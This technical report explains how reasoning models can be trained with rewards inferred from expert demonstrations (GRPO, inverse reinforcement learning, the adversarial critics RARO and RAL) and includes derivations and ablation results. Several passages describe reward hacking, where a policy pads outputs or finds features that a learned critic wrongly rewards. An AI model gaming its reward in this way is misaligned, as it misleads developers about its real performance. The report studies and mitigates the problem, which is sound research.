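# Learning rewards for reasoning models and agents from expert demonstrations when answers cannot be checked automatically

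## What is missing when no program can check the answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have used it to make language models better at reasoning, which means working through intermediate steps before giving an answer. Much of the progress came in mathematics and programming, where a computer program called a verifier can automatically decide whether an output is correct, for example by comparing it with a known answer.

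Much expert work has no verifier. If a contest problem in mathematics has the answer 204, a few lines of code can tell whether a model wrote 204. But no program can read a new abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and return "correct" or "incorrect", even though anyone can collect abstracts of proposals that the NIH funded, and a biomedical scientist can often tell a strong one from a weak one. Treatment plans have the same problem. Two good doctors may write different plans for one patient, so a new plan can differ from one doctor's and still be good. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as further examples, and attributes the difficulty to criteria that are hard to specify and wide variation among acceptable answers.

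Without a verifier, developers can pay people to compare outputs, then train a reward model on the comparisons. Cai and colleagues call this slow and expensive. Developers can also use a fixed judge, a language model that stays the same throughout training, to score outputs against a rubric. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that good rubrics often take domain expertise to write, and that the scores can become brittle once a model trains directly against them. Many fields have large amounts of expert work, such as funded abstracts, worked solutions and highly rated answers on question-and-answer sites. The methods in this report try to infer a reward from that work and use it in place of a verifier.

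### Training on a verifier's verdict

Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a well-known case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The model earned a second reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning inside designated tags, but the content of the reasoning was not scored. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without supervised examples, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

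The algorithm behind this is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each output against others that the model wrote for the same prompt. The model under training is called the policy, because in the mathematics it is a probability distribution over outputs. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the policy (16 in DeepSeek-R1), collects their rewards r, and turns each reward into an advantage:

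$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the verifier scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update raises the probability of the first and last answers and lowers that of the middle two. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training clips how much the objective can gain from changing an output's probability in one update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

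If only one of the four answers had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the advantages about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A graded score that gave a near miss more than a hopeless attempt would still separate the wrong answers.

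GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Its formula works with any source of r. In *DeepSeekMath*, a learned reward model supplied the scores. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the verifier version, in which the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. A reward inferred from expert work can also serve as r, and most of the methods that follow use it that way.

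DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in R1's reasoning training because its researchers had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Reward hacking, also called reward exploitation, means raising the reward in any way that doesn't involve doing the task better. The researchers did use learned reward models for general requests such as writing, where no rule applied, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because more steps on a preference-based reward could lead to hacking.

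### What an expert leaves behind

A demonstration is an example of expert work without a score. The expert may be a person or a stronger model, and demonstrations may differ in how much of the expert's work they record.

The simplest kind of expert demonstration is a reference answer, which gives the final answer to a prompt without the reasoning that led to it. Examples include the product of two numbers and a funded abstract paired with its title. A reference answer also leaves out the expert's failed drafts and other answers that would have been just as good.

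A reasoning trace adds the written steps that come before the answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses traces from two datasets. People wrote the solutions in GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems. Language models wrote the traces in MedReason, a clinical dataset, and doctors checked their quality. So humans don't always write the "expert" demonstrations. A trace shows one route to the answer and usually omits those the expert tried and dropped. It also doesn't mark which steps the solution needed.

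An agent acts in an environment over many steps, so the record of an expert's demonstration is a trajectory, the full sequence of the expert's observations and actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses the strict version of the problem in simulated physical control. The learner gets samples of expert trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no reward signal. A trajectory doesn't show the expert's reasons or what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

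All of these records contain only successes. A thousand funded abstracts give a learner no direct evidence of what a bad abstract looks like, so a method that learns a reward has to get its bad examples from somewhere else, often from the policy's own attempts.

### One score or many

Rewards also differ in how much of an output each score covers. An outcome reward gives one score to a whole output, while a process reward scores each token (the word fragment that a language model reads and writes), step or action.

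*DeepSeekMath* describes how outcome and process rewards differ in GRPO. With an outcome reward, every token in an output gets the same advantage, so a solution that goes wrong on its last line is penalised from its first word. With a process reward, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later one. If a three-step solution has normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, tokens in the first step get +0.5, those in the second get −0.5, and those in the third get −1. The faulty third step gets the largest penalty, but the sound second step is still penalised.

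Fanconi and colleagues put both kinds in one formula. Let r be the score for token t of an output y with T tokens, written for prompt x, and let m be a switch that is 1 where a score counts and 0 elsewhere:

$$R(y; m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A reward given only at the last token is an outcome reward, and one given at every token is a fully dense process reward. Denser rewards give more information about where the reasoning failed, but they are harder to get right. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and Fanconi and colleagues found that dense rewards can be harder to optimise stably than sparse ones.

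### Why imitation is the default, and where it falls short

The usual way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict each token of the expert's text from the ones before it. SFT needs no reward, verifier or samples from the policy, and it uses the same training procedure as pretraining. It often works well, but it has weaknesses that inferred rewards are meant to fix.

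One problem is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token of the expert's text from the expert's previous tokens. In use, it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake in line three of a proof, it has to write line four after an error, which the expert's correct proofs never contained. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when its own earlier choices determine the situations it meets. The paper also cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula, which gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps when ε is 0.001, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

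Their own remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This requires an expert who is available to answer during training, so an archive of funded abstracts is not enough.

The bound does not settle how badly this mismatch hurts language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token prediction as a case of behaviour cloning (the control literature's name for supervised imitation) and attributes the compounding errors seen in practice to imperfect fitting, through the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than to a basic limit of the method. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers the case where no model in the class can reproduce the expert exactly. Compounding is still avoidable there in principle, but computationally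 efficient algorithms can improve on plain next-token prediction only up to a limit. This case seems more likely when a small model imitates a much stronger expert. The T² figure is therefore a worst case and should not be the only argument for inferred rewards.

The other weakness of SFT is that it never scores the model's own attempts. It only raises the probability of the expert's tokens. As Fanconi and colleagues point out, a model that departs from the demonstrations has no explicit objective for comparing alternative steps or recovering from an error.

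With reference answers alone there is a further difficulty, which is mathematical. A reasoning model writes a trace z and then an answer a to a question q. To make the expert's answer likely, SFT would have to raise

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

which sums over every trace that could precede the answer. There are far too many to add up, as Cai and colleagues note. The simple way out is to train the model to give the answer with no working at all, and the results then depend heavily on the task. In the experiments of Bou and colleagues, SFT on reference answers reached 0.5% accuracy on multiplying four-digit numbers. It reached about 45% on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression inside a small Python file, and 94.5% on converting a text code for a molecule into its chemical formula, where it beat every reinforcement-learning run in the study. Bou and colleagues suggest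 that explicit reasoning may matter less for the chemistry task. That fits the numbers, though three tasks are not many. Anyone who proposes a learned reward should still run SFT first.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for IRL and identified its basic difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits the expert's behaviour perfectly but gives a learner no reason to prefer that behaviour.

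More data does not remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for an expert who usually but not always picks the better action (the Boltzmann-rational model), two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or both. Potential shaping gives every state a number and adds to each step's reward the discounted number of the state entered minus the number of the state left. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting point. S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

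Those changes leave the best behaviour unchanged, so they are harmless as long as the policy trains in the environment where the expert worked. They can matter when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors (how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one), or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. For a task like writing grant abstracts, however, there is no second set of demonstrations written under a different discount factor. The common response, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions until only one reward fits the data. Ng and Russell, for instance, preferred the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from worse ones.

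Ho and Ermon questioned the need to recover a reward when the goal is to act like the expert. They proved that running IRL with no constraint on the reward, and then reinforcement learning on the result, gives a policy that visits the same situations and takes the same actions as the expert, in the same proportions. They therefore aimed for that match directly, training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and rewarding the learner when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Because the learner is judged on whole trajectories of its own, the compounding of small errors is no longer the main concern. In practice, the method needs a looser notion of similarity, because exactly matching a finite sample would forbid everything the expert happened not to do in the recorded demonstrations.

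For language models, the looseness creates a dangerous ambiguity. Suppose the funded abstracts are both longer and better argued than the policy's. A reward for length and a reward for good argument both rank the funded abstracts higher, so the data cannot distinguish them. The difference appears only when the policy starts to optimise, because it learns to pad under the reward for length. A surface feature like length, which separates expert text from policy text without reflecting quality, is called a shortcut.

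The first question about any inferred reward is whether the policy can exploit it. Training samples a huge number of outputs from the policy and reinforces those that score well, so it is an efficient way to find outputs where the reward differs from the expert's actual standards.

The other question is how close training on an inferred reward comes to training on a verifier. Experimenters can measure this only on tasks that have a verifier, so they withhold it during training and use it only to grade the result. Bou and colleagues did this for multiplication, the Python puzzle and the chemistry task, and Cai and colleagues did it for arithmetic puzzles and general mathematics. Both groups used open models that are small by current standards. The methods are meant for harder tasks, such as writing a grant abstract, where a policy has much more room to earn reward through style than it does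 when the answer is a number or a formula.

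## How a reward is derived from expert examples

The obvious way to learn from reference answers is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that gives the experts' answers the highest probability. For a reasoning model, computing that probability requires summing over all possible reasoning traces, which is infeasible. Cai and colleagues instead adjust a reward until a policy trained on it would make the experts' answers likely.

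### From likelihood to a reward

Suppose a function r(a, q) scores an answer a to a question q. As in GRPO, training penalises drift from a fixed reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. With a coefficient β for the strength of the penalty, the policy maximises

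$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a,q)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, \exp(r(a,q)/\beta)}{Z(q)}$$

Here Z(q) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the logarithm of π* into J gives −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(q). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J.

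The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Scoring one point more than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

Now the likelihood can be written in terms of the reward. The log-probability of an expert's answer is

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid q) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q) + \frac{r(a,q)}{\beta} - \log Z(q)$$

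The sum over traces is still there, inside π_ref(a | q). But the reference policy is fixed, so this term stays the same when the reward's parameters φ change, and it drops out of the gradient. What remains is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^*}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a',q)]\Big)$$

Each update therefore raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. If the expert and the policy give an answer equally often, the two changes cancel. Estimating the averages requires only samples, which are easy to get from a reasoning model by generating a trace and an answer, then ignoring the trace.

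The second average strictly requires a policy that is optimal for the current reward, which would mean a full training run after every change to the reward. Cai and colleagues use the current policy instead and alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. Their proof covers the exact gradient and doesn't guarantee that this alternation converges.

### The best possible critic

The derivation works for any model that computes the reward r. Cai and colleagues use a critic trained alongside the policy to tell expert answers from policy answers, and they set r to the critic's probability that the answer came from the expert.

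Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out what an ideal critic would output. Their method, VARL, combines a critic with a verifier, but this calculation doesn't need the verifier. Let ρ be the probability that an expert gives a certain answer and π the probability that the policy gives it. If the critic trains on equal numbers of expert and policy answers with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, its output D for that answer contributes ρ log D + π log(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative, ρ/D − π/(1 − D), to zero gives

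$$D^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Suppose the possible recommendations for a patient are surgery, medication and waiting. Experts recommend surgery 80% of the time and medication 20% of the time, and they never recommend waiting. The policy currently recommends surgery 20% of the time, medication 30% and waiting 50%. The table gives the ideal critic's output D and two other rewards that can be computed from it.

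| Recommendation | Expert | Policy | D | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Medication | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The reward formula depends on how the critic is trained. Cai and colleagues' critic writes a verdict and receives 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its best strategy is always to name the more likely source. Without regularisation, it would move towards scoring surgery 1 and the other two recommendations 0, even though medication is much closer to correct than waiting.

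### Choosing the form of the reward

The logit, log D − log(1 − D), is the closest of the three to the maximum-likelihood derivation. For an ideal critic, it equals log(ρ/π). Substituting this into the formula for π*, with β set to 1 and the current policy as the reference, cancels π and leaves the expert's distribution, so one complete round of training would reproduce the expert exactly. In the example, the probability of surgery becomes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, that of medication 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, and that of waiting 0.

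The logit causes trouble as a reward because it goes to minus infinity as D approaches 0. A real critic would output something like 0.0001 for waiting, which gives a logit of about −9.2. Suppose GRPO samples four answers: surgery once, medication once and waiting twice. Their advantages are about +1.18, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99 with the logit as the reward, and +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90 with D. The two very low logits pull the group's mean down so far that medication, which the policy already recommends too often, gets more than two-thirds of surgery's advantage. The reward log D has the same problem with low scores, though it can never exceed zero.

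Damani and colleagues give a more general argument for D. VARL's reward is the verifier's verdict, 0 or 1, times some function g of the critic's output. Its average is the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average of g(D) among the answers that pass. For an ideal critic, the latter factor measures how closely the policy matches the expert, and g determines which measure it is. The logit gives the negative of KL(π‖ρ). If g(D) is simply D, the average is

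$$\sum_a \pi D^* = \sum_a \frac{\rho\,\pi}{\rho + \pi} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_a \frac{(\rho - \pi)^2}{\rho + \pi}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. The second equality holds because ρπ/(ρ + π) equals (ρ + π)/4 − (ρ − π)²/(4(ρ + π)), and the (ρ + π)/4 terms add up to 1/2. In the example, the divergence is 0.36 + 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.88, so the average reward is 1/2 − 0.88/4 = 0.28. Averaging D directly gives the same number, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.28. The average reward reaches its maximum of 0.5 exactly when the divergence is zero.

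In VARL, using the logit as the reward can also penalize success. If the KL divergence is 0.5, a policy that passes the verifier 60% of the time gets an average reward of −0.3, while a worse policy that passes 20% of the time gets −0.1. Using D instead prevents this because D is never negative. D also stays between 0 and 1, which limits the variance of the policy's updates.

Without a verifier, the sign of the reward mostly doesn't matter, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. It still matters if training gives malformed outputs a reward of zero, as Bou and colleagues do. Zero is the lowest possible reward when the reward is the critic's score D, but with the logit of D, a malformed output would get a higher reward than every valid answer the critic scored below 0.5. Bou and colleagues chose D because it was more stable in their experiments. Fanconi and colleagues use the logit for reasoning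 traces, so there is no consensus on which form to use.

### Training against an outdated critic

The link to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence assumes that the critic is ideal for the policy it is scoring. In practice, the critic stays fixed during each policy update. If its scores stay fixed for too long at 0.8 for surgery, 0.4 for medication and 0 for the third option, the policy gets the highest average reward, 0.8, by recommending surgery every time. Matching the experts, who recommend medication to one patient in five and surgery to the rest, would get only 0.72.

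The KL penalty helps prevent overshoot only if it is strong. With β at 0.1 and the current policy as the reference, the optimal policy chooses surgery about 97% of the time, medication 3% and waiting 0.1%. Damani and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.001 for story writing and no KL penalty on their other tasks, so preventing overshoot depends mainly on updating the critic often and the policy in small steps.

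After the overshoot, a retrained ideal critic would score surgery 0.45 and medication 0.88, so the next round would push the policy back towards medication. Bou and colleagues saw a similar sawtooth in the reward when they trained models to write abstracts. The reward rose as the policy found features that the critic wrongly rewarded, then fell as the critic learned to recognise them.

If the policy matches the experts, surgery scores 0.8/1.6 and medication 0.2/0.4, so both get 0.5. Waiting no longer appears in either set of answers. All advantages are zero and, in the ideal case, the policy stops changing. But a real critic is slightly noisy, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 become advantages of +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so noise alone produces full-sized updates. Damani and colleagues leave out the division. Cai and colleagues found that a critic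 judging one answer at a time ended up guessing and made training unstable, so they used a critic that compares the expert's answer with the policy's.

### Resemblance and quality

In the example, the score for surgery fell from 0.8 to 0.45 even though the patient and the recommendation stayed the same. The critic's score measures how often experts give an answer relative to how often the current policy gives it. The score is therefore a poor measure of progress, because a policy that gives an answer more often than experts do can average 0.8 against an outdated critic, while a policy that matches the experts exactly averages 0.5 against an up-to-date one.

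The scores can still be useful for ranking answers at a given point in training, since GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. When Bou and colleagues trained a model to multiply, the critic's accuracy at telling expert answers from the model's fell towards chance as the model improved, but its scores remained correlated with how close an answer was to the correct product.

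Scoring answers by their resemblance to the experts' also misjudges quality when the experts' habits are a poor guide. If waiting were the best choice for this patient, the ideal critic would still score it 0, because no expert in the data recommended it. If surgery and medication were equally good, the critic would still push the policy towards an 80/20 split. The split also doesn't show why experts differ. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that two standard models of choice predict identical behaviour. In one, the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. In the other, which economists use, the agent always takes the option with the highest payoff, but part of each payoff is random and hidden from the observer. An expert who recommends medication 20% of the time could fit either model.

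Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, using 22,000 Python programs with human fixes. With the critic as its only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as the human programmers had, but its fixes were no more accurate. When the reward also required passing the tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. They suggest that a demonstration shows the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly. Bou and colleagues may have had better results with multiplication because a number has little to imitate except its value.

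### What a reusable reward would need

A developer might hope to keep the trained critic and use it as a permanent measure of quality. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for simulated control. They point out that Ho and Ermon's classifier can't serve as a reward after training, because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 everywhere. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own probability into the critic:

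$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here s is the current state and a is the action. Comparing this with the ideal critic gives exp f = ρ, so f is the log-probability of the expert's action. In the medical example, f would be −0.22 for surgery and −1.61 for medication, whatever the policy did. However, f still measures how common a recommendation is among experts.

When a reasoning model is scored only on its answers, AIRL's formula has the original difficulty again, because it needs π(a | q), a sum over traces that is infeasible to compute. The formula could work at the token level, because the probability of a single token is easy to compute. Fanconi and colleagues adapt AIRL to reasoning traces, but their critic is an ordinary token classifier that does not include the policy's probability.

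Fu and colleagues also wanted a reward that would still lead to the right behaviour if the environment's dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) changed. They prove that only a reward that depends on the state alone can do this for all dynamics. AIRL therefore writes f as the sum of a state-only reward, g(s), and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and training reaches its optimum, g equals the true reward up to a constant. In experiments, AIRL roughly matched Ho and Ermon's method when the environment stayed the same and did far better when it changed.

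The proof also requires decomposability, meaning that a function of the current state and a function of the next state can be separated when only their sum is known. *f-IRL* (2020) calls this condition mild, and all of its test environments satisfy it. The condition may not be enough even in control problems, since *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that meet it but don't yield a transferable reward.

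Text generation is deterministic, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, but the other conditions are harder to meet. If the whole answer counts as one action, the state is just the question, and a state-only reward gives every answer the same score. If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and a state-only reward can distinguish answers, but decomposability fails. Each state contains the previous one, so credit can always be moved from the current state to the next. For example, suppose we add one point to the state "I recommend" and subtract one from every state that can immediately follow it. Without discounting, every complete answer has the same total as before, so the two rewards cannot be told apart from any set of demonstrations.

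Even without AIRL's guarantee, a critic may still be useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues kept their critics and used them to pick the best of 16 reasoning traces written by a different model, sometimes on a different dataset. This was more accurate than random choice in all 18 combinations they tried, by up to 13 percentage points. However, their critics had learned something closer to correctness than to resemblance to the expert, because policy traces that reached the expert's answer counted as good examples, while those with other answers and deliberately corrupted expert traces counted as bad ones. Choosing among 16 traces also gives a model far less opportunity to exploit the critic's mistakes than thousands of training updates do.

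## Critics trained on expert final answers

The derivation leaves many practical choices open, such as whether the critic should receive one answer or two, and how to keep the critic from falling behind the policy or getting too far ahead. RARO (Cai et al.) and RAL (Bou et al.) make these choices differently. Both need only questions and the experts' final answers. The critic never receives the reasoning trace that the policy writes before each answer, so any improvement in the policy's reasoning comes from feedback on its answers.

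### One training round in RARO

RARO stands for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. "Relativistic" means that the critic compares two answers to the same question. A single language model acts as both policy and critic, depending on the prompt. One of the training tasks is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. A round of training goes like this:

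1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question in the batch, each with its own reasoning trace.
2. The training program pairs each answer with the expert's answer to the same question and leaves out the traces.
3. The critic reads the question and the pair, reasons in writing, and then either picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie.
4. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie, and 0 if the critic picks the expert's.
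5. The critic judges another set of pairs, half from the current round and half from earlier ones. It earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie, and 0 for picking the policy's.
6. GRPO updates the model once, on the policy's outputs and the critic's outputs together.

In one example, the four numbers were 20, 45, 10 and 23. The critic calculated that (45 − 23) + (20/10) is 24 and that (20 + 45 × 2) − 23 is 87, and it picked the first. Its prompt asked for the correct answer and did not mention experts. RARO's critic therefore starts with the pretrained model's knowledge of correct arithmetic, and training on expert answers probably helps it apply that knowledge more reliably. On tasks where the pretrained model is poor at recognizing good answers, the critic has much more to learn from the examples.

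Cai and colleagues balance the policy and critic roles by weighting their losses. They use equal weights on Countdown and give the critic 8/9 of the total weight on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they found that it introduced bias.

### Why the critic compares pairs and can declare a tie

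Cai and colleagues first trained the critic to classify a single answer as the expert's or the policy's. If both answer π to an integral, "π" is labelled "expert" in some training examples and "policy" in others. The critic can then only guess the label, so the policy's correct answer receives a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

A critic that sees both the policy's answer and the expert's can detect that they match, but if it has to choose one, it still has to guess. Suppose the policy writes four answers that all match the expert's, and the critic's guesses give them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the update makes two correct answers more likely and the other two less likely. If the critic instead declares four ties, every answer earns 0.6, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

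The critic earns 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should declare one when it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. At 52%, for example, picking the likelier answer would earn only 0.52 on average. For poetry, Cai and colleagues set the tie reward at 0.5, which is what a coin flip earns on average, so declaring a tie earns no more than guessing.

After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of its outputs. The finished 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of the DeepMath test problems. If its accuracy during training was similar, many of the ties must have gone to wrong answers that the critic couldn't tell from right ones. Those wrong answers earned a reward of 0.6, the same as correct answers that tied.

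### Forgetting, shared weights and the ablations

The stored pairs in step 5 come from a replay buffer, which keeps all past expert and policy answers. In the earlier example, the patient's doctors recommend surgery or medication but never waiting. Once the policy also stops recommending waiting, no current answer contains it. A critic that trains only on current answers then gets no further evidence that waiting is wrong, and its score for waiting can drift upwards. The policy can then return to waiting and earn a high reward until the critic learns again to score it low. Cai and colleagues saw this kind of cycling when they removed the buffer. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to declaring ties. Only the critic trains on the stored pairs, while the policy still learns from fresh answers.

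Using one model for both roles avoids keeping two large models in memory and lets a single update train both roles. A RARO training step took 330 seconds on DeepMath, compared with 250 for verifiable-reward training on the same hardware, and 310 compared with 270 on Countdown. RARO also needs more steps, because the critic must learn to tell the answers apart before its verdicts are useful. Cai and colleagues suggest that sharing a model might help each role learn from the other, but their evidence is weak.

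They tested each part by removing it and training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath again:

| Version of RARO | Accuracy (%) | Effect on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 41.3 | Policy reward and answer length grow steadily |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 | None described |
| No tie option | 38.6 | None described |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 | High variance in the policy's reward |
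| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 | Critic always declares a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | Severe oscillation, then collapse into ties |

Each figure has a standard deviation of just under 2 points, which Cai and colleagues estimated by resampling the 635 test problems. The 1.9-point benefit of sharing one model, about 12 problems, could easily be chance. The 5.9-point loss without the replay buffer is much harder to dismiss, and the training curves support it. However, resampling the test set doesn't capture how much results would vary between training runs, and adversarial training can be erratic.

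SFT on the same expert answers reached 35.7%. Without the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning, RARO did no better and used far more computing power. The size of the tie rewards mattered less. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% when Cai and colleagues varied the critic's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60 and the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6.

### RAL's separate critic

RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning) goes back to judging one answer at a time. Its critic is a separate model that reads the question and a final answer, then outputs one token with no written reasoning. The token is A if the critic judges that the answer came from the expert, or B if it judges that the answer came from the policy. The policy's reward is the probability the critic assigns to A. The critic is trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

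RARO's results suggest that a critic like this should end up guessing, but guessing does less damage in RAL. In RARO's single-answer version, the reward depended on a verdict sampled from the critic, so a critic that was 50% sure gave a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. RAL uses the probability directly, so the same critic gives 0.5 every time. An unsure critic can also still give a slightly better answer a slightly higher score. Bou and colleagues' critics don't reason, and RARO failed when its critic didn't reason, but their critics also have no option to call a tie, so they can't collapse into always choosing it. They also used newer models, with critics often larger than the policy, so we can't tell from the two papers which of these differences matters most.

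Because the critic is a separate model, it can become so accurate that it recognises every policy answer. All the rewards are then close to zero, and the small differences between them may be mostly noise. To prevent this, Bou and colleagues keep a running average of the critic's accuracy on current answers and skip its updates while the average is above a threshold, usually 75%. After 50 skipped updates in a row, they update the critic anyway so that it keeps up with changes in the policy. For multiplication, they used a threshold of 90% and skipped at most 20 updates in a row.

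For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues added two more stabilisers. One was a replay buffer of policy answers from the last 500 batches, which supplied a third of the critic's training examples. The other was a second copy of the critic, used only for computing rewards. The reward copy changes slowly:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\phi + 0.005\,\phi$$

Here φ stands for the weights of the critic in training and φ̄ for those of the reward copy. At this rate the influence of an old set of weights halves about every 138 updates, so the policy's reward doesn't change abruptly after every batch. But the reward copy is always somewhat out of date, which gives the policy longer to exploit a mistake in it.

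Bou and colleagues' only ablation varied the size of the critic, so it isn't clear how much the pauses, the replay buffer or the averaged copy helped. There is some indirect evidence that replay helped. During training on grant abstracts, the critic's accuracy on the policy's current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high, so it could apparently still detect tricks the policy had used earlier.

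Smaller precautions keep the critic from relying on easy clues. Malformed outputs never reach it, since stray reasoning text would immediately identify the policy. For abstracts, the program collapses all line breaks and repeated spaces in both the expert's and the policy's text. For multiplication, the critic's prompt describes the expert answers as exact products, and for the Python puzzle it lists the rules of a valid solution, so the critics do not have to work out the goal of these tasks from examples alone. For grant abstracts, the prompt asks only whether the abstract is real or model-generated.

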